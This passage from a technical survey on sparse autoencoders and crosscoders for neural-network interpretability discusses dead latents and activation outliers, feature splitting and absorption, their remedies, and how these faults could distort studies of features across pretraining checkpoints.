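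Crosscoders can also miss features that really are exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by competition for latents. A shared latent is penalized in both models but also improves both reconstructions, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive one. If there are too few latents to represent every feature, an exclusive latent has to respond to more inputs to match the benefit of a shared one. In the models they compared, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Exclusive latents were also more active in a simulation with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

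This doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues, because an L1 crosscoder can mislabel many shared features as exclusive and still have too little capacity for the truly exclusive features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents shared by design, giving them the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 of the usual penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the latents exclusive to one model became easier to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserved some latents for each model by fixing their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. In a simulation with known features, this recovered more of the features exclusive to one model but generally produced more false positives.

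Reserving latents works for two models but is awkward for a long training run. A feature could be present in any of seven combinations of three checkpoints, or any of more than four billion combinations of 32. Restricting the groups to unbroken stretches of training would reduce the number for 32 checkpoints to 528, but would exclude features that disappear and return.

Small changes raise a related difficulty, which could matter for neighboring checkpoints. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models that developers had fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as hiding a particular word. Even with BatchTopK, the common features of both models took most of the available places, because the rare changes made little difference to the reconstruction error. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations and allows only non-shared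 latents to explain it:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\|_2^2$$

Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, and $z_\Delta$ contains the values of the non-shared latents, with all others set to zero. Across ten fine-tuned models, the method found latents that changed the trained behavior when researchers steered with them. Its explained variance stayed within about 1 to 2 percentage points of a standard crosscoder's. Because the method looks for differences by design, its latents need a causal test before anyone treats them as real changes.

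*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, uses BatchTopK and then checks the latents that appear specific to one condition. A further test can return these latents to the shared group. The study also trains a null crosscoder on data with no systematic difference between conditions, and it interprets condition-specific latents only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many as the null one. Pretraining studies could use the same comparison, since any crosscoder may produce some latents that appear condition-specific.

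The table compares the designs, with separate rows where two versions of a design have different blind spots.

| Design | What counts as the same feature | What it can detect | What it cannot detect or easily gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched by direction | Similar decoder direction | Features that persist without rotating much | Rotated features, which look lost; real turnover versus chance differences between SAEs |
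| Separate SAEs, matched by activations | Activity on the same inputs | Features that persist through rotation | Whether a missing match is a real loss or a failure of one SAE |
| Warm starting | Same index in successive SAEs | Gradual changes in direction or meaning | Whether an old feature changed or a new one took over its latent |
| Fixed SAE from one checkpoint | Same direction | When that checkpoint's directions become readable elsewhere | Features missing from that checkpoint; rotation versus loss |
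| Fixed SAE from pooled activations | Same direction | Changes in strength and firing rate along stable directions | Short-lived features; rotation versus replacement |
| Crosscoder | Activity on the same inputs, with one value for all checkpoints | Changes in strength and direction, measured separately | Changes in which inputs activate a feature; with an L1 penalty, weak features versus absent ones |

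## Dead latents

All the designs in the previous section rely on the dictionary's latents being in use, but often many aren't. A latent is called dead if it never or almost never activates. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in SAEs they trained without countermeasures, and they mention an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste capacity, so the live ones may have to cover several features each. They also complicate studies of training, because the number of live latents at each checkpoint depends partly on how many stayed live during the SAE's own training, and not only on how many features the network has gained.

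### Where papers draw the line

Nobody can test a latent on every possible input, so each paper needs a cut-off for calling one dead. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without firing. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on the weather model GraphCast and used a cut-off of 5 million activations. Barez and colleagues instead suggest using a rate, with latents that fire on fewer than 0.01% of inputs treated as dead, but say the threshold should depend on the setting.

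Stecher and colleagues use a much stricter threshold in their study of Pythia checkpoints, counting a latent as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of samples. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 is dead by this definition but alive by all the others. Percentages of dead latents from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a strict threshold also counts working latents for rare topics as dead.

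### Why a dead latent gets no gradient

Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would change the loss. For latent $i$, let $w_i$ be its encoder weights, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $a_i$ its pre-activation, the value that goes into the ReLU. The gradients on one input are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\;\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\;x$$

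where $\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]$ is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. If $a_i$ is negative, then $z_i$ is zero and so are both gradients. A latent with a negative pre-activation on every input never gets a signal to move, however badly the SAE reconstructs its inputs. The same happens in a TopK SAE to a latent that is never among the $k$ largest.

Such a latent can revive only if something else changes. The other latents may shrink, which lets it into the top $k$. Many SAEs also subtract a shared bias $b$ from every activation before encoding and add it back after decoding, so a change in $b$ shifts every latent's pre-activation.

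### Activation outliers

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Simon, Adams and Zou investigated why the same SAE works on one network and fails on another. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead latents fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

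They had expected to find that something went wrong during training, but most of these latents were dead before the first training step. In the affected layers, a few coordinates of the activation have a large value that hardly changes from one input to the next. These outliers give the activations a large mean $\mu$, which splits each latent's pre-activation at the start of training into two parts:

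$$a_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the second part depends on the input, so if the first is very negative, no input can offset it.

Suppose a layer produces only two activations, (10, 1) and (10, −1), so the mean is (10, 0). A latent with encoder weights (−0.6, 0.8) points away from the mean. With all biases at zero, its pre-activations are −6 + 0.8 = −5.2 and −6 − 0.8 = −6.8, so it is dead. A latent with weights (0.6, 0.8) has pre-activations 6.8 and 5.2. It fires on both inputs, so whether it fires does not distinguish them. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and both latents then fire on the first input but not the second.

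Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. In the example, $\gamma$ is 10. For randomly chosen encoder weights, the constant part of the pre-activation varies between latents $\gamma$ times as much as the other part varies between inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, the largest upward swing of the varying part is about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is therefore dead if its constant part lies further below zero than that, which gives

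$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to one latent in 100,000 for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$, and it never exceeds 50%, because half of all random directions point towards the mean.

TopK leaves more latents dead, since a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input. For an SAE with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, the formula becomes $\Phi(2.42 - 4.26/\gamma)$, which is about 98% for $\gamma = 15$. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of the latents in its SAE were dead at the start.

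The researchers then compared $\gamma$ with initial death rates in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$ and 0.82 for latents that never rose above zero. Deaths also rose steadily with $\gamma$ in synthetic data where the researchers set $\gamma$ themselves, which makes it less likely that other differences between the models explain the correlation. The formula overestimates deaths in layers where activations occasionally swing much further than a normal distribution predicts, because those swings activate some latents that would otherwise be dead. The researchers normalize each token's activation before computing $\gamma$. Without that step, the correlation across the layers of one vision model was −0.61.

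### Slow revival

Training revives dead latents at two very different speeds. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that were above zero but outside the top $k$ mostly revived within about 200,000 steps, as the latents above them shrank. Latents stuck below zero could revive only as the shared bias learned the mean, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, none of this second group revived. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, the bias had learned only 50–70% of the mean after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

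The two-dimensional example shows why a partly learned mean is of little use. If the shared bias has reached $(b_1, 0)$, the dead latent's pre-activation on its better input is $-0.6(10 - b_1) + 0.8$. This is positive only when $b_1$ exceeds 8.67, so the bias must reach 87% of the mean before the latent fires.

The bias learns the mean slowly because live latents learn to reconstruct it first. The gradient of an encoder weight contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the mean, while the gradient of the bias doesn't. Once the live latents reconstruct the mean, most of the error that would have moved the bias is gone. With every other weight frozen, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had learned only 87% after a million.

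Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have about the same $\gamma$, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, but the mean is about 160 times as large in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, the dead share had fallen to 83% for ESM3 and hadn't changed for AlphaFold3.

### Remedies

Resampling gives a dead latent new weights, usually taken from an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), the procedure runs every 500 steps and resets any latent that has been inactive for 1,000 steps. Resampling can work well. The ReLU SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with four rounds of resampling, had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. But the version in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) switches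 off when more than 80% of latents are dead, so it doesn't help in the worst cases. Resampling would also make it harder to track latents by index across a warm-started series of SAEs, because a reset latent keeps its index while its direction becomes unrelated to the old one.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues instead gives dead latents a gradient of their own. It takes the error that the live latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error:

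$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. This adds about 10% to the cost of training. Combined with encoder weights that start out parallel to the decoder directions, it left only 7% of latents dead in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. The 90% without countermeasures came from a smaller SAE on GPT-2, so the two figures aren't a before-and-after pair.

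The auxiliary loss does little for latents whose pre-activations start far below zero. In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, the dead latents pass through a ReLU before they reconstruct the error, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. The loss helps mainly by keeping other latents from dropping below zero while the set of top $k$ latents changes. It makes a large difference when $\gamma$ is between 10 and 20 and very little above 30.

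Centering removes the cause by setting the shared bias to the mean of the activations before training starts. The table gives before-and-after figures. The two rows on Gemini embeddings, which are vectors a Google model uses to represent whole texts, come from *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026). The other rows come from Simon and colleagues. Evo1 is a genome model, and DINOv3-B is a vision model.

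| Activations | When measured | Remedy | Dead before | Dead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, layer 24 | End of training | Auxiliary loss | about 75% | about 25% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | End of training | Centering | about 75% | near 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | Start of training | Centering | 98% | under 5% |
| Evo1, layer 14 | Start of training | Centering | 96% | 73% |
| Evo1, layer 14 | Start of training | Whitening | 96% | 0% |
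| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | Start of training | Centering on the ordinary mean | 58% | 92% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | Start of training | Centering on the geometric median | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini embeddings, k = 64 | End of training | Auxiliary loss | 29% | 0.4% |
| Gemini embeddings, k = 128 | End of training | Auxiliary loss | 14% | 2% |

Centering worsened the dead latent problem on DINOv3-B because a few tokens with enormous activations pulled the ordinary mean away from the typical token. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, is much less sensitive to these outliers. On Evo1, latents die because 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and the latents that happen to align with those directions take nearly all the places in the top $k$. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This prevents latents from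 dying but also changes the task, since the SAE then has to reconstruct minor directions as accurately as major ones.

Latents that are active at the start of training can still die if the L1 penalty is too strong. A centered ReLU SAE on an image generator began with no dead latents and ended with about 80% dead under the largest penalty that Simon and colleagues tried. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the optimization to keep latents from dying during training. This brought the share of dead latents close to zero on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents.

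Dead latents remain a problem in very sparse SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, about 34 of them active at once. When they allowed only 15 active latents, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs despite the auxiliary loss. It rose more in Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to pass the cut-off, and the researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor solution. Giving each subset its own auxiliary loss reduced the problem. SAEs with an L1 penalty avoided it as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. MacMillan and Ouellette saw a similar pattern in GraphCast, where sparser SAEs took longer to revive their dead latents and some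 never revived them all.

Reviving latents improves some dictionaries but not others. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents captured 73. But when Bouchacourt and Brison used their SAEs to search medical documents, the auxiliary loss left search quality about the same on their training corpus. On other collections, search quality was worse in 3 of 10 comparisons and about the same in the rest.

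### Why a rising count of live latents can mislead

In the Gemini SAE with $k = 64$, the auxiliary loss raised the number of live latents by 41%, from about 6,500 to 9,180, on the same embeddings. If those two dictionaries had come from successive checkpoints, the network would have seemed to gain thousands of features.

A study of checkpoints would normally keep its SAE settings fixed, but the death rate can still vary. In ESM3, the same SAE had about four times as many live latents in some late layers as in some early ones. The death rate could also vary across checkpoints if the activation mean or its outliers change as the network trains. A falling $\gamma$ would then increase the number of live latents even if the network represented the same number of features, and a rising $\gamma$ could hide a real increase in features. Growth in the overall scale of activations could also hide an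 increase, even at constant $\gamma$, because the bias needs more steps to learn a longer mean.

This is an inference, because Simon and colleagues tested only finished models, and nobody seems to have directly measured $\gamma$ and death rates across the checkpoints of a single training run. Earlier research offers some indirect support. It traced a related kind of outlier partly to the choice of optimizer, which can affect a model only through training.

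The size of the error probably depends on the type of network. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Even in the worst layer, only 4% of latents were dead at the start for Pythia-70M and 10% for Pythia-410M, and centering removed them all. This suggests the error is small at the last checkpoint of the models that most training studies use, but it may not be small at early checkpoints. Vision transformers tend to have more severe outliers, so counts of their live latents, such as those of Järve and colleagues, need more caution. Crosscoders have a related problem in that more of their latents are dead when they span distant checkpoints.

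Short SAE training adds to the risk because dead latents have little time to revive. Stecher and colleagues train each SAE for 4,000 steps and count a latent as born if it is alive at one checkpoint and has no match at the previous one. If more latents survive SAE training at the later checkpoint, some of the extra ones will count as births. This can't easily explain their whole result, because they also found many disappearances early in the network's training, and a steady rise in live latents would inflate only the number of births.

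A study can reduce the problem by centering each checkpoint's activations on their own geometric median and reporting $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents for every checkpoint, with the same cut-off and number of test inputs. This is straightforward for separate SAEs but harder for a shared dictionary. Du and colleagues subtract a single mean from their whole pool of checkpoints, so any checkpoint with a different mean keeps a constant offset, which could make a latent dead only at that checkpoint. Subtracting each checkpoint's own mean would avoid this, but it would also remove any real change in the average activation.

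## Feature splitting and absorption

A dictionary with no dead latents can still divide up a network's features in a misleading way, especially when the features form a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, one feature (the child) occurs only when a more general one (the parent) does. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S.

Feature splitting replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, typically in a larger dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs that fit its description, because a more specific latent has taken over its role there.

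*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case of absorption. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for an initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

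Ablation confirmed that the model uses the probe's direction within the "short" latent. When asked for the first letter of "short", the model relied on this latent far more than on any other. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, ablating the latent had no significant effect.

### Why sparsity favors absorption

A small example shows why an SAE learns this. Suppose a network produces only three activations, built from two perpendicular unit vectors, $w_1$ for "starts with S" and $w_2$ for "short". A faithful dictionary contains $w_1$ and $w_2$, while a merged dictionary contains $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so its second latent includes the parent direction $w_1$.

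| Activation | Probability | Latent values, faithful | Latent values, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $w_1$ | 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, $\sqrt{2}$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only sparsity separates them. The average L1 costs are

$$\text{faithful: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.40, \qquad \text{merged: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.34$$

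L0 is 0.4 for the faithful dictionary and 0.3 for the merged one. The merged dictionary therefore scores better on either measure, although its first latent no longer fires on every word that starts with S.

An ordinary encoder can produce the merged values with all biases at zero:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((w_1 - w_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,w_2 \cdot x\big)$$

The first latent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, so the latent's activation on $w_1 + w_2$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. Its decoder direction is still exactly $w_1$, so someone who looked only at the decoder would see a perfect "starts with S" latent.

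Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. Absorption depends on this hierarchy. If $w_2$ sometimes occurred alone, the merged dictionary could not reconstruct it, because latents can't take negative values.

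### When absorption is optimal

Absorption can also be partial. Suppose the parent has strength $a$, the child has strength $b$, and the child's latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the parent. The L1 cost of an input with both features is then

$$(1 - \alpha)\,a + \sqrt{\alpha^2 a^2 + b^2}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the penalty falls from 2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. Every small step toward absorption lowers it, so gradient descent can move gradually from the faithful dictionary to the merged one. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to prove that an L1 penalty favors absorption when reconstruction is equally good. They reach the same conclusion for TopK, but there the number of active latents drops only at full absorption, since both latents are active until then.

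Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, goes further and shows that a parent and child with different directions can't both appear in any optimal L1 dictionary. The proof uses a condition that every pair of latents must meet. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\bar z_2$ the second latent's mean value. On the inputs where the first latent is off, the scaled values

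$$\frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

must cover a range that includes $-\cos\theta$. If a child is always off when its parent is off, the only scaled value is −1, so $\cos\theta$ has to be 1 and the two directions are identical.

The faithful dictionary in the example fails this test because its directions have a cosine of 0. In the merged dictionary, the second latent is sometimes active while the first is off, and its scaled values run from −1 to 9, which includes the required −0.71. The pair therefore passes, and it also passes with the two latents' roles reversed.

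The result assumes a strict hierarchy and the best possible latent values for every input, but a real encoder may not find those values. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal. Still, Dorrell found no violations among about 3,700 active latents of a GPT-2 SAE on the dataset used to train it, so real dictionaries seem to obey the constraint.

A different explanation is that training can get stuck at solutions with absorption. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) consider a "dog" feature made up of several breeds. One latent might respond only to border collies and another to the remaining breeds. They show that this pattern can be a partial minimum, where the error isn't zero but changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce it. Their analysis leaves out biases and requires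 very sparse features. A partial minimum also may not be a local minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together might still reduce the error.

The explanations suggest different fixes. If training only gets stuck in absorption, better optimization could avoid it without changing the loss function, but if absorption lowers the loss, the loss function has to change. The worked example supports the second explanation for L1, since the merged dictionary has a lower loss than the faithful one. Each explanation could be true of different SAEs.

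Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for nearly the opposite outcome, in which several children collapse into one latent for their parent. They give each child the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to each other. Here $\alpha$ measures how much a child differs from its parent. If $k$ children are active at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

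$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For two active children with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. The formula compares only these two options, and TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one. Even so, TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings.

### How common the faults are

Measuring absorption requires a property whose correct value is known, so researchers use a token's first letter. Chanin and colleagues train a linear probe for each letter and look for the latents that detect the same letter. They keep adding latents as long as each one raises the set's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. If a letter needs more than one latent, they count it as split. In one SAE, L had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase.

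They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fires. A token counts as a case of absorption if ablation shows that one latent matters much more than the rest, and if that latent's direction partly aligns with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

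This measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents share its role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already moved the spelling information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues developed a version that works at all layers and counts partial and shared absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption decreased at higher L0 and increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A larger dictionary has more room for specific latents, and a stricter limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one latent in place of two.

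Absorption rates also vary greatly between models. The BatchTopK SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained, with an average of 100 active latents per input, had absorption scores of 0.19 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.15 on Llama 3 8B and only 0.007 on Qwen3 8B. Training the SAE on twice as much text gave a score of 0.21 for Gemma, so longer training didn't remove the problem. The absorption rate on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, and it may be equally poor for an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

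### Remedies

Matryoshka SAEs penalize gaps in general latents, because smaller parts of the dictionary also have to reconstruct the input. In the worked example, suppose the first latent also has to reconstruct each activation alone. The squared error on $w_1 + w_2$ is then 1 if it fires and 2 if it doesn't. But this requirement can also distort the latent's direction. On its own, the first latent would reconstruct best if it tilted 22.5 degrees from $w_1$ toward $w_2$, mixing some of the child into the parent.

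Jin and colleagues instead add a consistency penalty, called C2R, that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a feature. For each latent, C2R finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction and adds the norms of the two latents' activations over a batch. It then multiplies this sum by the squared cosine between the two directions, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

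For a batch of ten inputs that matches the probabilities in the example, the faithful directions have zero penalty because they are perpendicular. In the merged dictionary, each latent's list of values has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the squared cosine is 0.5, which gives a penalty of 1.41. Without the cosine factor, the penalties would be 2.73 for the faithful dictionary and 2.83 for the merged one, and a child latent that absorbs 41% of the parent would give the lowest penalty. The penalty therefore depends heavily on the cosine factor to favor the faithful dictionary. When the researchers removed the factor, reconstruction became much worse.

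The table shows their results for SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All values except those for dead latents are averages over five runs. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalizes similar decoder directions without considering how active the latents are. The output score ranges from 0 to 1, like loss recovered, but measures how much the model's predictions change.

| SAE | Absorption score | Latents per letter | Output score | Dead latents |
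|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 | 4.61% |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 | 0.90% |

Matryoshka reduced absorption most but made reconstruction slightly worse. C2R removed about two-thirds of the absorption without harming reconstruction, although doubling the strength of its penalty did harm it. The penalty could also suppress real features that happen to have similar directions. The differences in splitting are too small to rank the methods, because across 26 letters, an average of 1.04 latents per letter means one extra latent in total, and 1.10 means two or three.

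The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each child latent has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires, which rules out absorption between the two. Training periodically moves dead children to other parents. On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE had about as much splitting and absorption as a Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed activations better, but its rigid structure left many latents dead. Building in hierarchy doesn't always reduce splitting and absorption. The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best of all but had more of both than a TopK SAE.

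These remedies may matter less for the small models that studies of training often use. When Karvonen and colleagues tested how well SAEs could remove an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on Gemma 2 2B but not on Pythia-160M. They suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

### Whether a correct dictionary size exists

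If a network has a fixed number of features, the natural dictionary size is one latent per feature. Tang and colleagues assume a fixed number and show that a dictionary with at least that many latents can reconstruct activations almost perfectly using the true directions, if those directions overlap little. But with extra latents, other dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and some of them contain none of the true directions. Using one latent per feature doesn't guarantee that an SAE learns the true directions either, since the synthetic SAE of Chanin and colleagues had four latents for four features and still learned absorption.

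Dorrell argues that the best L1 dictionary keeps splitting as it gets wider. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent pointing at that input can reconstruct it with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, splitting continues until each ray of data has its own latent. A ray contains all the inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias. In Dorrell's worked example, the data lies on two rays, $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, and the merged dictionary has one latent for each.

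Simple data can therefore have a natural dictionary size. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. But this size is the number of rays in the data, which can be far larger than the number of features. Ten features that are each on or off can produce 1,023 different nonzero combinations, each on its own ray.

Splitting features more finely doesn't necessarily produce basic units either. As Chanin and colleagues recount, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

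In benchmarks by Karvonen and colleagues, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable latents, but absorption got worse. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists, partly because separate training runs on the same activations give inconsistent dictionaries.

For now, it is safer to treat dictionary size as a choice of resolution. One latent for the letter L may suit a study of spelling, while separate uppercase and lowercase latents may suit a study of formatting. Dictionary size therefore affects how many features a network seems to gain during training, and it can also affect when a particular feature seems to appear.

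### How the faults could distort a timeline

Nearly all the direct evidence for splitting and absorption comes from finished models and synthetic data. Ge and colleagues noticed occasional splits in their pretraining crosscoder, but claims about how either fault would change a feature's apparent history are mostly inferred from how the fault arises.

Feature splitting could be mistaken for the network learning a new feature. Suppose that 8% of inputs are commas, 2% are question marks, and one SAE has a single latent for both. The SAE trained on the next checkpoint has more live latents, including one for each mark. If each latent is either on or off, the old punctuation latent has a correlation of 0.88 with the comma latent and 0.43 with the question-mark latent. With a cutoff of 0.7, the comma latent would count as the old feature and the question-mark latent as a new one, even though the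 network hadn't changed.

A gradual change in the network could also look sudden in the SAE. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, with two active children and a penalty of 0.5, separate child latents give a lower loss than the parent latent once $\alpha$ passes 0.5. If the children slowly became more distinct during training and $\alpha$ crossed that threshold between two checkpoints, the SAE could switch from one latent to several.

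Absorption could make a feature seem to narrow during training. In the worked example, suppose an early checkpoint represents only "starts with S", on 30% of inputs. The network later learns "short", which accounts for a third of those inputs, and the SAE's "short" latent absorbs the parent feature on that third. The parent latent's firing rate falls from 30% to 20%, although the network still represents the initial S on the same inputs as before.

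In a crosscoder, absorption could make a feature seem older than it is. A faithful "short" latent would have a decoder norm of 0 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one. On "short", the penalty would be 2 for the parent latent and 1 for the "short" latent, a total of 3. A merged "short" latent could add $w_1$ at the early checkpoint and $w_1 + w_2$ at the late one, with a penalty of $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the merged latent has a norm of 1 at the early checkpoint, where the network had no feature for "short". BatchTopK would also favor the merged latent, because it needs one active latent instead of two.

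Researchers can test for these errors. If a larger SAE trained on the earlier checkpoint already has the supposedly new latent, the apparent birth was probably a split. If a linear probe still detects the initial S in "short" after the S latent stops firing there, the latent has narrowed but the network's feature hasn't. The second test works only for properties people can label, and it may fail at early checkpoints if the model can't yet spell.

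A latent that fires only when another does may still not be its child. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times and dates that also fired weakly on political words, which made a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" look like its child. They therefore also trained a probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and required both latents' decoder directions to align with it.

When a single SAE is applied to every checkpoint, Dorrell's pairwise test might show where the dictionary no longer fits. Violations of the test increased when Dorrell applied a GPT-2 SAE to more distant layers, and also appeared on French, German and code datasets. Dorrell didn't try the test on different checkpoints.

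## Pretraining studies with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Few studies that trace features through pretraining check for feature splitting or absorption. This omission matters most when each checkpoint has its own dictionary, because researchers then have to compare dictionaries that may have divided the same features differently.

Six projects have trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint. Xu and colleagues, Stecher and colleagues, Järve and colleagues, and Inglis (2024), in *Sparse Features Through Time*, follow individual latents through training. A group studying Japanese-English models compares whole dictionaries without linking their latents, first in Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), *How LLMs Learn*, and then in a larger revision, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*,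 apply the last checkpoint's dictionary to all the earlier checkpoints.

| Study | Network | Checkpoints | Dictionary | Link between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inglis | Pythia-70M | Several | One SAE each | Matched latents |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-410M | Nearly 60 of 154 | ReLU SAEs | Warm start |
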